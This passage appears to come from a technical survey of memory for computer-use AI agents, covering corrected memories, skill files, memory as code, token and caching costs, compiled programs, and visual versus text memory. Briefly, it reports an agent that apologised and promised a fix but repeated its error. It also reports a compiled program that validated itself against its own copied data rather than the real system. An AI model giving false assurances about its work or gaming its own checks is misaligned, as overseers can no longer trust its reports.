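*VerificAgent* (Nguyen, Desai and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test. An agent running on OpenAI's computer-use-preview model started with some knowledge supplied by experts, practised on 50 Office tasks and wrote down what it learned. Experts then removed or corrected the false entries. On 36 PowerPoint tasks, the agent completed 9 (25%) without memory, 17 (47.2%) with its uncorrected memory and 19 (about 53%) with the corrected version. The corrections added only two successes, which is encouraging but very weak evidence that editing helps.

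The paper's error analysis can't add much, because it assumes that a corrected memory contains no wrong or missing knowledge. It does show why editing the memory has limits, since in 61% of the failures that remained after the corrections, the agent had a correct plan but carried it out badly.

Corrections also take time. Reviewers needed about seven minutes to check 50 entries with a tool that highlighted suspicious phrases, compared with an hour using a spreadsheet. But Nguyen and colleagues note that an assistant in regular use might produce thousands of entries a day. Even with the tool, checking 3,000 entries would take about seven hours.

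Zhang and colleagues tested a broader kind of control with 132 people who built web applications with a coding agent. One group used automatic memory, another used an editable text file, and the third used MemoSync, which has people approve new entries, shows which ones the agent will use and checks afterwards whether the agent followed them. The MemoSync group performed significantly better at the task than the others and did not report a higher workload. The text-file group could also edit its memory, so editing alone cannot explain the advantage. The memories contained project rules and preferences rather than records of how to complete tasks, but the same tools could be useful for those records too.

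Eleven of the 12 developers interviewed said they couldn't tell whether the agent had used, ignored or misapplied a particular entry. One had asked an agent why it hadn't followed an instruction. It apologised, promised to fix the problem and made the same mistake again. To check whether the agent followed each entry, MemoSync therefore uses a separate model call to compare the entry with the finished work, rather than relying only on the agent's own account.

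How people make a correction also matters. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied personal assistants that can save a user's mistaken views and act on them later. For one assistant, the failure rate on related later tasks was 36.3% without a correction, 33.6% after the user took back the mistaken view in conversation, and 30.3% after explicit edits to the memory. But asking an agent to make the edit is risky, since most requests to change or delete an entry failed in *HEAMS*. The manager should check that "Exchange" is gone from the file and from any stored runs that could lead a model to write the rule again.

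Linking each lesson to the run it came from would make such checks easier. Lee and colleagues built these links into a system called WikiTrace, mainly so that the agent could look up the evidence, but a person could also follow them to check a suspicious rule. For example, under one ExpeL rule, a household task was finished once an object was next to a lit lamp, although the original run showed otherwise. Averaged over eight test sets, agents scored 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with lessons alone and 90.2 when they could also open the source runs.

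### Skill files

Many developers now keep an agent's procedures in skill files. *SkillsBench* (2026) describes the usual format, a folder with a file named SKILL.md. The file starts with the skill's name and a one-line description, which the agent uses to decide whether the skill is relevant. Instructions follow, and the folder can contain other resources. Huang and colleagues describe skills as explicit, portable and shareable. Because skills are ordinary files, a team can review changes and restore an old version, as it would with code.

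The shop could have a skill file called "Process a return", with a warning not to confuse refunds with exchanges. If the agent has to open the file before using it, the record of the run will show whether it did. An unopened file can't explain the agent's behaviour, but opening a file doesn't prove that the agent followed it.

Agents don't always find the right skill. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents with suitable skills written by people. Agents performed substantially worse when they could choose whether to load these skills than when they had to load them, and worse still when irrelevant skills were added. When agents had to search a collection of 34,000 skills that didn't include the suitable ones, they did little better than with no skills.

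*UI-Mate* (2026) avoids this problem by letting the user choose the workflow. The user records a task on a Mac, and a model turns the recording into a workflow that the user can revise and attach to a later task. The software stores manual edits separately so that the model can't overwrite them.

Whether a skill helps also depends on who wrote it. In *SkillsBench*, skills prepared by people raised success by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points, while skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered it by 8.1 to 11.5. A file can therefore look like a sensible procedure and still make an agent perform worse. Those agents were not working from a collection of past runs, so the result doesn't contradict Jiang and colleagues' finding that skills distilled from successful runs can help.

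Written guidance can also fail to help because it doesn't address the agent's main difficulty. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex on 17 programming tasks, with 288 runs in total, and found no measurable effect of context files on correctness. The agents mostly failed at designing and connecting the new code, and the files contained little that could help with that. The study was too small to rule out effects of less than about 10 to 15 points.

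### Memory as code

Another way to address the auditing problem is to store experience as code instead of free text. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes an agent that writes what it learns as Python code in two parts. One part defines the kinds of object in the environment and how they behave, for example that a closed container must be opened before its contents are accessible. The other contains procedures, which must use those definitions.

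After each task, a model decides what is worth learning and writes or revises the code. The software then runs every stored procedure with the new definitions and rejects the update if any crashes. A new definition replaces an old one with the same name, so two versions can't coexist as they might in a text file. During a task, the agent sees a short index and requests the full code when it needs it, which leaves a record of what it consulted.

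Of the eight methods compared using GPT-4.1 mini, this one had the best average rank across the measures on three benchmarks, though it wasn't best on every one. The table shows task success for four of the methods. PlanCraft is a text version of crafting in Minecraft.

| Method | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | PlanCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, without memory | 20.8% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 33.6% | 37.3% | 29.9% |
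| ExpeL | 30.2% | 60.1% | 36.8% |
| Object-based code | 34.8% | 41.7% | 49.6% |

The experiments measured how well the agent performed, but not how easily people could audit its memory. Code is more orderly than a long list of lessons, but a shop manager who doesn't program would find the code harder to read. Running the procedures can catch broken references and some inconsistencies but, as the paper acknowledges, can't show whether a rule is true. For example, a procedure that selects "Exchange" for every refund would run without an error.

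This code is also only guidance, unlike a compiled workflow. The agent can ignore or misapply a correct procedure, just as it can a written lesson.

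## What textual memory saves and what it costs

A memory's efficiency depends on four quantities: the number of steps the agent takes, the length of the prompt at each step, the resources used to judge runs and write entries, and the resources saved by avoiding retraining. Papers often call a memory efficient because the agent finishes in fewer steps, but a memory can do well on one of these quantities and badly on another.

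### When a memory pays for itself

Leaving retraining aside for now, suppose an agent without memory takes $s_0$ steps per task and reads $p_0$ tokens at each step. With memory, it takes $s_m$ steps and reads $p_m$ tokens. If writing the memory takes $W$ tokens and the agent then uses it for $N$ tasks, the memory saves tokens when

$$\frac{W}{N} + s_m\,p_m < s_0\,p_0$$

On WebArena, Wang and colleagues report an average of 7.9 steps without workflows and 5.9 with them. If we ignore the cost of writing, the condition becomes

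$$\frac{p_m}{p_0} < \frac{s_0}{s_m} = \frac{7.9}{5.9} \approx 1.34$$

Workflows could therefore lengthen the average prompt by about 34% before they used more tokens than they saved. In Enomoto and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1's prompts with accessibility trees averaged about 7,000 tokens. For prompts of that length, the break-even point is roughly 2,400 tokens of workflows.

The tokens used to write workflows lower this limit, especially when the agent uses the workflows for only a few tasks. If writing them took 50,000 tokens and the agent used them for ten tasks, they could lengthen the prompt by at most about 22%. With 100 tasks, the limit would rise to 33%. These figures assume that a model writes the workflows once, from existing examples. An agent that learns online runs a judge after every task and often writes new workflows too, so its overhead per task doesn't shrink in the same way.

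The condition also treats a failed attempt as if it were worth as much as a successful one. The agent with workflows completed 35.5% of tasks, compared with 15.0% for the agent without them. That works out at about 17 steps per completed task with workflows and 53 without, so by this measure the prompt could be more than three times as long and still break even. (This assumes that the averages include failed attempts, which Wang and colleagues don't make clear.)

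### What prompt caching changes

The costs so far assume that every input token has the same price, but providers now charge much less for text at the start of a prompt that they have recently processed. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal price to store this text and, on most of its recent models, a tenth of the normal price to read it again. Using the same opening text in ten requests then costs 2.15 times the normal price of processing it once, instead of ten times. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the same basic storage price and lower read prices on its newest models, at 5% of the normal price for Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.5% for Claude Fable 5.2.

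Memory benefits from this because the agent rereads the same entries at every step. Let $m$ be the length of the memory and $o$ the length of the rest of the prompt, and suppose that only the memory gets the discount. With a storage price of $w$ and a read price of $r$, both relative to normal input, memory saves money when

$$s_m\,o + m\,[\,w + (s_m - 1)\,r\,] < s_0\,o$$

Here are the limits for Wang and colleagues' step counts at Claude Opus 5.5's prices, again without writing costs.

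| Arrangement | Longest memory that breaks even, relative to the rest of the prompt |
|---|---|
| No caching | 0.34 |
| New memory text for each task, cached during the task | 1.3 |
| Same memory text for many tasks, already cached | 6.8 |

These limits are generous because an agent's instructions and history can be cached too, and avoiding a step would then save less money. If the same discount applied to the whole prompt, the limit would return to roughly 0.34.

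The discount also depends on where the memory goes. A provider can reuse stored text only up to the first difference between two prompts, so changing a memory entry near the top makes everything after it more expensive. Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, measured this effect with research agents that had 10,000-token standing instructions. As a baseline, they prevented any reuse by putting a unique code at the start of the prompt. Allowing reuse cut costs by 41% to 80%, depending on the model. They didn't test memory, but changing retrieved entries at the top of a prompt would have much the same effect as the code.

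A fixed collection of workflows for one website suits caching. Synapse retrieves different runs for each task, so its prompts would cache better with the permanent instructions first. Cached text also expires, after as little as five minutes with Anthropic's cheaper storage option, so an agent that handles one refund a day pays to store its memory again each time.

An agent that reads more can cost less. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares Hippocam, an agent that keeps a long, mostly stable history, with A-Mem, which retrieves notes and puts them before each task. On 150 tasks that required choosing the right software tool, Hippocam read 232,500 input tokens per task and A-Mem read 65,000. But only 30,400 of Hippocam's tokens were uncached, compared with 52,700 of A-Mem's. Hippocam cost $0.0173 per correct answer and A-Mem cost $0.0271.

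That advantage holds only if a cached token costs less than about 15% of an uncached one, and on a set of medical diagnosis tasks Hippocam was slightly more expensive. Over 300 tool-choice tasks, 34% of Hippocam's cost went on the calls that condense its older history. Each rewrite of that history also changes the start of the prompt, so the next calls have to process it again at the uncached price.

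### Fewer steps, but not always

The 2024 saving of two steps per task did not hold up well with newer models in the WebArena retest, where Ouyang and colleagues counted steps as well as successes.

| Backbone model | No memory | Synapse | Workflows | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.8 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 7.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.0 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 7.3 |

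With Claude, workflows raised the average number of steps from 8.0 to 8.9, and success fell slightly. Even a very short workflow could not have saved tokens, because the prompt would have had to be 10% shorter to offset the extra steps, and adding a workflow makes it longer.

ReasoningBank reduced the number of steps with all three models. An agent can also take fewer steps by giving up sooner, so Ouyang and colleagues separated successful runs from failed ones.

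| Website | Steps saved on successful runs | Steps saved on failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Shop administration | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| GitLab | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Reddit | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The savings were larger on successful runs on every website, so early stopping can't be the main explanation. On the shopping site, successful runs fell from 6.8 steps to 4.7, a drop of 31% (Ouyang and colleagues write 26.9%). The agent with memory completed more tasks, so the two groups of successful runs don't match exactly, but the extra tasks were probably harder. In one task, the agent had to buy the best-rated men's shoes that met certain conditions. It took 29 steps without memory, many of them spent looking for a way to filter by "Men", and 10 steps with a memory item about filtering by category.

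*Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents* (Bi, Hu and Nasir, 2025) reports a larger saving. Its system, PRAXIS, stores single actions instead of whole runs. Each entry records the agent's goal and internal state, the action, and the page before and after it. When the agent chooses its next action, PRAXIS looks for entries whose pages resemble the current one and ranks them by how well their recorded internal state matches the agent's current state. An agent that reaches the shop's return form can therefore retrieve what happened the last time it was on that form, even if the earlier task began differently.

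They tested it on REAL, a benchmark of 112 tasks on copies of 11 popular websites.

| Backbone model | Steps without memory | Steps with PRAXIS | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 27.7 | 20.8 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.9 | 22.3 | 23% |
| Llama 4 | 19.8 | 16.2 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2 | 21.0 | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 24.2 | 20.7 | 14% |
| Average | 25.2 | 20.2 | 20% |

The saving in steps is consistent across quite different models, and average success rose from 40.3% to 44.1%. The step counts include only tasks the agent solved at least once in five tries, and these tasks can differ between the agents with and without memory. All three researchers work for Altrina, the company whose agent they tested.

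The PRAXIS paper describes the result as better cost efficiency but doesn't report token counts or prices. By the break-even condition, the retrieved entries could lengthen the prompt by about 25% before the savings disappeared. Since PRAXIS can retrieve different entries at every step, it may also benefit less from caching than a memory that stays the same for a whole task.

### Tokens per task

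Ouyang and colleagues did count tokens, including those spent on judging runs and writing memory. An agent without memory used 50,847 tokens per task. They don't name the model, but the improvement in success they quote with these figures matches the one for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Using that model's step counts, we can check each memory against the break-even condition.

| Memory | Increase in tokens per step that the saved steps could offset | Actual increase | Tokens for judging and writing | Total compared with no memory |
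|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse | 5% | 16% | 2,594 | +15% |
| Workflows | 8% | 14% | 5,553 | +17% |
| ReasoningBank | 17% | 13% | 3,748 | +4% |

None of the three methods reduced total token use. Only ReasoningBank saved enough steps to offset its longer prompts, but judging and writing then used more tokens than it had saved. ReasoningBank still looks worthwhile because it used about 13% fewer tokens per completed task than the agent without memory, while Synapse used 11% more and workflows 7% more.

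Other measurements also show that memory usually adds tokens. In *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026), agents using GPT-4.1 mini averaged 29,000 input tokens per task without memory and 31,000 to 42,000 with memory, depending on which of seven methods they used.

### How each form spends its tokens

Including whole runs in the prompt uses many tokens because the model receives them again at every step. This is especially true on websites, where a single page can be far longer than a complete ALFWorld run. Synapse shortens pages to reduce the token count, and it stores no summaries, which saves the work of writing them.

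Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, show how much full transcripts can add to costs even when tasks are short. Their agents had to remember facts from earlier conversations, such as an agreed refund amount, rather than routines. On the simplest customer-support tasks, the average cost was $0.00046 without memory, $0.00066 with a list of extracted facts and $0.00126 with full transcripts. Agents without memory failed every task that depended on an earlier fact, so even full transcripts were useful. But in each of the three domains tested, the best alternative to transcripts produced 2.7 to 3.9 times as much additional success per additional dollar as they did.

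Workflows are much shorter than runs, but Agent Workflow Memory loads all of a website's workflows for every task. Checking whether an order has shipped also loads the routines for returns, reviews and wish lists. The online version adds workflows after each approved task, so the prompt keeps growing unless someone removes old ones. Ouyang and colleagues' version retrieved entries from only one past run, so their 14% increase probably understates what the original system would add. One advantage of loading everything is that a fixed collection is easy to cache.

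The main expense of hierarchical planning is extra model calls. Agent S needs several before its first click, and more to review its progress and write its summaries. The summaries may be short, but each call has its own prompt and output, and output costs five times as much per token as uncached input on Claude Opus 5.5. Removing the hierarchy from Agent S2 cut model calls by 44%, which gives some idea of the expense, although that figure covers the whole planning system and not just its memory.

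### Retraining avoided

Textual memory usually takes less compute to set up than retraining, but more to run. *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026) compared the two with a small Qwen 2.5 model. On competition mathematics, building a memory took 10.5 hours and reinforcement learning took 19.5. On an instruction-following benchmark, the times were 2.7 and 9.7 hours. But in a separate test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, every agent with memory used more tokens per problem than the agent without it.

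Training can therefore become the cheaper option if the agent does enough work. The number of days before it pays for itself is

$$d = \frac{C_{\text{train}}}{V\,\Delta T\,c}$$

where $C_{\text{train}}$ is the cost of training, $V$ the number of tasks per day, $\Delta T$ the number of tokens saved per task and $c$ the price of a token. *TRACER* (2026) works through an example for a system that learns which tool outputs to keep in the prompt. That is a different job from remembering past tasks, but the arithmetic is the same. Training costs $2,800 and saves about 39,000 tokens per session. At 1,000 sessions a day and $3 per million tokens, it pays for itself in about 24 days.

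If all the saved tokens would otherwise have been cache reads at Claude Opus 5.5's price of $0.20 per million, the same training would take almost a year to pay for itself. Cheap cached input therefore strengthens the case for keeping experience as text, at least where the text stays the same from one prompt to the next.

### Compiling a routine into a program

With all of these memories, the agent still runs in a loop in which a model reads a prompt before each action. García-Carrasco and colleagues remove this loop for recurring tasks. Their compiler, itself a language-model agent, takes records of successful runs and writes a program of the kind described earlier, in which most steps are ordinary code and a model makes only limited choices. A step can also have a model write free text, but that text cannot determine which step comes next.

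The compiler runs its program in a copy of the apps, compares the resulting changes with those in the recorded runs, and repairs the program until they match. The runs are the compiler's only description of the task. In an early experiment, one program made its own copy of the data it had seen and tested itself against that, so the researchers added a rule that every value must come from the real system.

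The method was tested on three kinds of request in AppWorld. One was to move a wake-up alarm and disable the others, which requires two small decisions: which type of alarm the user means and whether to move it earlier or later. The program for song requests needs no model, because ordinary code can read the year and the word "before" or "after" from the request.

| Request | Model calls per run | Agent's cost per run | Program's cost per run | Runs needed to repay the initial cost |
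|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow popular artists in a genre | 1 | $0.002247 | $0.000023 | 50 |
| Move one alarm and disable the rest | 2 | $0.001573 | $0.000034 | 41 |
| Remove songs by release year | 0 | $0.004111 | $0 | 31 |

Across 30 new instances, using the programs instead of the agent cut the median cost from $0.002276 to $0.000023 and the median time from 46 seconds to 0.6 seconds. The programs solved all 30 instances and the agent solved 29. Caching doesn't explain the cost gap, since the agent already received 88% of its input at the cached price. Without that discount, the agent would have cost about 11 times as much.

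The last column rearranges the break-even condition to give the number of runs after which the program pays for itself. This is $C/(a-r)$, where $C$ is the cost of recording the runs and compiling the program, $a$ is the cost of an agent run and $r$ is the cost of a program run. A business whose agent has already done these tasks has the recordings anyway, so we can count only the compiling, which lowers the numbers to 32, 27 and 13 runs.

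García-Carrasco and colleagues also gave a model all the recorded runs in one prompt and had it write the code for each new task from scratch. This solved all 30 instances too, but it cost three times as much as the agent, even though 90% of the input was cached. The recorded runs contained enough information to do the tasks, and the expense came from rereading them for every task.

The programs are much less flexible than an agent with a text memory. Every wording in the test had already appeared in the recorded runs, and only the users, dates and other data were new. When the compiler received a single run, it treated details of that request as fixed parts of the procedure, so the alarm program solved four of ten instances and the song program two. Three runs fixed this, but only because they covered the ways these requests varied.

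A refund program for the home-goods shop could handle any order number, but it might have no step for a customer who wants a refund on two mugs from a set of four. An agent that had read a refund workflow could at least look for a quantity field on the form. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest using a compiled program when one fits the request and an agent otherwise, but they haven't tested such a system.

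## What text leaves out of visual interfaces

If the home-goods shop redesigns its order page and replaces the "Return item" link with a small curved arrow beside each product, an agent could miss the arrow for two reasons. It might receive only the page's code or accessibility tree, where an unlabelled arrow appears just as "button". Or it might see the page but rely on notes from an earlier run that don't mention an arrow.

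The complaint by Xie and colleagues about multimodal information covers two problems. Synapse and Agent Workflow Memory work from text alone, while Agent S takes screenshots as input but stores only words. Only the second problem is a weakness of textual memory itself, because a developer can fix the first by adding a screenshot to the prompt without changing the memory.

The first problem may also matter less than expected. Xie and colleagues list a GPT-4o agent without memory that completed 41.9% of AndroidWorld's 116 phone tasks when it read only the accessibility tree, and 36.6% when it also received a screenshot with numbered marks. Their own Mirage-1 agents, which saw only screenshots but had a large memory of skills, completed between 40.5% and 43.1%. An agent that read the tree without any memory therefore did about as well as agents that had the whole memory system but saw only screenshots.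 GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models read screens far better, so this comparison is weak evidence of what screenshots add now. It does show that a tree can contain most of what an agent needs when an app's developers have labelled their buttons.

### One demonstration, two formats

In October 2026, Roh, Park and colleagues tested the second problem in *Learning How to Remember* by giving one agent the same past experience in words and in pictures. Their agent runs on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model that can read images, and always sees its current screen as a screenshot. At each step, the software retrieves one step from a successful past run and adds it to the prompt. The test varies only the format of the screen from that past run.

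In one example, the past task was to find a one-way flight from Melbourne to Auckland in the Booking.com app. The text and image versions both contain this instruction, the position of the tap and a note that the tap was on the "Flights" button. The text version also describes the page in two sentences and lists the words on it, such as "Flights", "Car rental" and "Taxi". The image version has a screenshot instead.

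The researchers used three phone benchmarks. AITW (Android in the Wild) and LearnGUI consist of recorded tasks, and the score is how well the agent's actions match the recorded ones. MobileMiniWoB++ is a phone version of MiniWoB++, and the score is the share of 92 tasks the agent completed.

| Memory | AITW | LearnGUI | MobileMiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 23.5% | 58.7% |
| Text | 48.8% | 35.6% | 53.3% |
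| Image | 49.3% | 37.4% | 57.6% |
| Both | 47.1% | 26.9% | 60.9% |

On the two recorded benchmarks, most of the benefit came from having a relevant example, whether as text or images. Text gave the agent 93% of the improvement that images gave on AITW, and 87% on LearnGUI. The half-point gap on AITW could easily be chance. The 1.8-point gap on LearnGUI is more likely to be real, but Roh and colleagues don't report a significance test for it.

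On LearnGUI, giving the agent both text and images lowered the score almost to the level without memory. On MobileMiniWoB++, the agent did best with both, and either one alone was worse than no memory, but the differences were small. It completed 56 tasks with both, 54 without memory, 53 with images and 49 with text.

The better format also depends on the model. Roh and colleagues repeated the test with UI-TARS-7B, a model trained specifically to operate interfaces. Text scored 2.2 points higher than images on AITW and 2.8 points lower on LearnGUI, and the two differed by a single task on MobileMiniWoB++.

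The test favored text in two ways. First, the descriptions of old screens came from structured data supplied with each benchmark, rather than from a model looking at the screen: text annotations for AITW, captions and descriptions of each element's function for LearnGUI, and the accessibility tree for MobileMiniWoB++. An agent that has only a screenshot would have to write its own description and might get it wrong. Second, the text version lists nearly everything written on the page. The summaries in Agent S are much shorter and leave out far more, so these results don't show how much an agent loses by relying on such summaries.

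The "image" version also keeps the text of the task, the action and the note about what the action was for. The experiment therefore measures what a screenshot adds to a written record of an action, not whether screenshots can replace text.

### When the old screenshot helped

A case from AITW shows how text can omit a highlighted selection. The agent's task was to search for a Dell Alienware computer on Walmart's website, and the results were already on the screen, so it only had to report that it had finished. The software retrieved a step from a similar search on Amazon. In that step's screenshot, the search text was highlighted because the user was still entering the query. The text version listed the query, some suggestions and the controls for selecting text, but not the highlighting. The agent unnecessarily pressed Enter again when given the text version, but correctly reported that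 the task was complete when given the screenshot.

The screenshot probably made it obvious that the Amazon search was at an earlier stage. Roh and colleagues caution that single cases like this don't isolate a cause, but this one fits the pattern they found over many steps. Images had a larger advantage on crowded screens, after the first step of a task, and for actions concerning the state of the task or system, such as reporting completion. The advantage was smaller for taps, swipes and other actions that depend on position.

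This last result is surprising, because people often defend visual memory by saying that words can't convey exactly where a button is. But the agent can already see the button on its current screen, so an old screenshot may be more useful for recognising which stage of a task the agent has reached.

Text did better in another AITW case. The agent had to get from a Costco sign-in page to Best Buy's website, and the retrieved example showed a similar page. With the text version, the agent correctly tapped the address bar, but with the screenshot, it tried to type "bestbuy.com" without selecting the bar first.

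Since neither format was best at every step, Roh and colleagues built a selector called SwitchMem that chooses between them. To train it, they ran the agent's model with each version of the memory and recorded the model's internal state just before it chose an action. They then took the difference between the two states:

$$d_i = h_i^{I} - h_i^{T}$$

Here $h_i^{I}$ is the internal state at step $i$ with the image and $h_i^{T}$ the state with the text. A simple classifier can partly predict from $d_i$ which version will lead to the better action. A small network then learns to estimate the classifier's output from the current situation and the two versions of the memory, so the agent doesn't need to try both in use. The network gives each version a score $q$, and SwitchMem shows the image if

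$$q_i^{I} - q_i^{T} \geq \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the researchers set in advance.

SwitchMem scored 51.4% on AITW, 38.1% on LearnGUI and 63.0% on MobileMiniWoB++. It beat the best fixed option by 2.1, 0.7 and 2.2 points, respectively. The first two gains are statistically significant, but the third is a difference of only two tasks and is not significant. On the two recorded benchmarks, the selector also beat a policy that showed images equally often but at random steps, so the gain came from showing them at the right time.

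These gains are small compared with the 7 to 14 points that a retrieved example added on the recorded benchmarks. The selector also needs the model's internal states, which companies don't normally reveal for models such as Claude and GPT. Developers using those models would have to rely on simpler rules, such as showing a screenshot only when the page is crowded.

### Screenshots that hide the important part

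A stored screenshot preserves every icon, but the agent still has to notice the right one. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko et al., June 2026) describes an agent that had to add the "Dissolve" transition to a slide in LibreOffice Impress. The settings were behind a small icon in the right sidebar. Without memory, the agent tried the "Slide" menu at the top. With a full screenshot from a similar task, it looked for the correct icon but clicked in the wrong place. It succeeded when the memory showed only the part of the screen around the icon.

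Choi and colleagues tested this more broadly with GPT-5.4-mini on 316 OSWorld tasks. A language model read the records and labeled the causes of each failure. The labels were misunderstanding the task or what to do next, misreading the screen, failing to find an operation hidden in a menu or behind a shortcut, and aiming at the right target but missing it. A run can have several labels, and the percentages in the table are shares of all tasks.

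| Memory | Average task score | Misunderstood the task | Misread the screen | Missed a hidden operation | Missed the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 82.6% | 73.1% | 67.1% | 27.5% |
| Full screenshots | 20.4% | 75.0% | 69.6% | 78.8% | 36.1% |
| Cropped screenshots | 25.8% | 72.4% | 68.3% | 60.3% | 32.1% |
| AGMem | 27.2% | 67.1% | 32.3% | 52.5% | 22.5% |

With full screenshots, the agent understood the task and the state of the screen somewhat better, but it missed hidden operations and visible targets more often. The screenshots raised the score by only 2.1 points, less than the expected error on 316 tasks. Choi and colleagues think that irrelevant parts of the old screens distracted the agent. Synapse addressed a similar problem with HTML in 2023, also by showing the model less of the page.

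AGMem, the system proposed in the paper, finds the important region by comparing the screenshots before and after an action. It expands the area that changed to the nearest window, panel or dialog box, then stores this crop with the action and a short label for the subtask. AGMem searches only runs that cover similar subtasks. If a model detects that the agent has made a mistake, AGMem retrieves examples of recovering from such mistakes.

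Cropping alone accounts for 5.4 of the 6.8 points gained over full screenshots. AGMem's other parts added only 1.4 points, which is odd given that the share of tasks in which the agent misread the screen fell from 68.3% to 32.3%. Perhaps most of the tasks where the agent stopped misreading the screen still failed for other reasons, or the labels aren't very reliable.

AGMem helped less on other tasks. On WebForge, a set of browser tasks, the agent completed one of 50 tasks whether it had no memory, full screenshots or AGMem. On recorded desktop tasks, it got 25.8% of steps right without memory, 28.1% with full screenshots and 28.8% with AGMem. The study also didn't test textual memory, so it shows that some ways of storing images work better than others, but not that images work better than text.

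Roh and colleagues included AGMem's crops in their own comparison, where the crops scored lower than full screenshots on all three phone benchmarks: 45.4% against 49.3% on AITW, 28.4% against 37.4% on LearnGUI, and 52.2% against 57.6% on MobileMiniWoB++. A phone screen shows much less at once than a desktop, so there is less clutter to remove and more risk of cutting off something useful. Roh and colleagues also tested the crops without the narrower search or the recovery examples, and with a different model. Developers would be safest testing cropping on the kind of screen their agent will use.

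### The same notes with and without pictures

*MementoGUI* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of selected image regions. As an agent works, the system selects steps worth remembering and stores a short summary of each with a crop of the relevant region. The researchers removed the crops but kept the learned system for writing and condensing summaries, then measured how well the agent's actions matched recorded actions on GUI-Odyssey, a set of phone tasks that often involve several apps.

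| Memory of the current task | UI-Venus-1.5-8B | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text summaries | 62.2% | 45.5% |
| Learned summaries, no images | 64.2% | 47.6% |
| Learned summaries with image regions | 67.7% | 48.3% |

The images added 3.5 points with one model and 0.7 with GUI-Owl. Better summaries added about two points with both, so they helped GUI-Owl more than the images did. On a second benchmark, where a model judge compared the agent's actions with the recorded ones, UI-Venus scored slightly higher without the images (1.53 against 1.41).

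This experiment covers notes that the agent takes during a task. Images may be especially useful there because the agent might need to recall exactly what it saw a few screens ago, while examples from other tasks don't have to be so exact. MementoGUI can also retrieve summaries and image regions from past tasks, but Zeng and colleagues didn't test those with the images removed. They did find that past examples need to be chosen carefully. UI-Venus scored 67.7% with notes on the current task alone. Its score fell to 64.4% when the software added the past run with the closest embedding, which was no better than adding a random one, and rose to 68.3% when a trained model chose the examples.

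### Mirage-1's multimodal skills

Xie and colleagues address the limits of text with a three-level memory. The lowest level contains execution skills, which are records of particular runs, such as a search for the weather in London on April 1st. Each record includes the screenshots, the actions and the purpose of each action. A model combines similar records into a core skill, written as a function such as `search_weather(location, date)`. It then groups related functions under a meta skill such as `search_web()`, which also covers searches for news and encyclopedia articles.

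For a new task, a planner finds suitable meta skills by comparing text embeddings, looks at the core skills under the best match and writes a list of subgoals. Another module, the Decision Reflector, checks proposed actions at regular intervals. It uses execution skills to predict what an action will do and scores the action from 0 to 10. If the score is below 5, the agent must propose another action.

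The two upper levels are made of code and text, so the planner works from written memory, much as the Manager in Agent S does. Only the execution skills are defined to include images, and it is unclear how much the agent uses old screenshots even there. The published prompt for the Decision Reflector has room for three example records, but the only screenshots it explicitly mentions are from the current attempt.

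Xie and colleagues tested different combinations of the three levels on AndroidWorld.

| Skills available | Task success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 37 |
| Execution | 32.7% | 38 |
| Execution and core | 35.3% | 41 |
| Core and meta | 38.8% | 45 |
| All three | 42.2% | 49 |

The two levels without images accounted for eight of the 12 additional tasks. Execution skills added one task on their own and four when the other levels were present. But removing the execution skills removes their written goals and actions along with their screenshots, so even those four tasks can't be credited to images. To find out what the images contribute, the researchers would have to remove only the screenshots.

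Mirage-1 also compares its three-level memory with Synapse-style exemplars and with workflows, and the three-level memory did best. This shows that its way of organising skills worked well on that benchmark, but not that textual memory failed because it lacked images. Most of the paper's evidence favours text and code, provided the memory is well organised.

### Past runs as vectors

A more radical alternative is continuous memory, which stores experience as numerical vectors and feeds them directly to the model. In *Design Space for Scaling Continuous Memory in Multimodal Computer-Use Agents* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a model that can process images reads a complete run, including its screenshots, and a small additional network reduces the result to eight vectors. The agent receives these vectors before its ordinary input, and each takes up as much room as one token.

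Wu and colleagues write that a run often takes up more than 15,000 tokens, so ten runs could fill 150,000, while the vectors for those ten take up only 80. The agent can therefore consult far more past runs, and in their tests it performed better as they increased the number from 3 to 50.

The researchers compared this method with their own versions of ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory on several models from the Qwen family. The table shows average success over nine groups of web tasks, with each group counting equally.

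| Backbone model | No memory | ReasoningBank | Workflows | Continuous memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.4% | 22.8% | 21.8% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 22.9% | 24.6% | 25.0% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.5% | 17.5% | 13.1% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.9% | 22.7% | 22.1% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 22.5% | 28.4% | 27.2% | 33.9% |

Continuous memory did best with all five models, beating the better textual method by 2.6 to 14.4 points. Its advantage was smaller on OSWorld, where the success rate with Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 3.9% without memory, 4.7% with ReasoningBank and 8.9% with continuous memory. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the rates were 18.1%, 19.0% and 20.9%, and the two-point difference between ReasoningBank and continuous memory could well be chance on a benchmark of this size.

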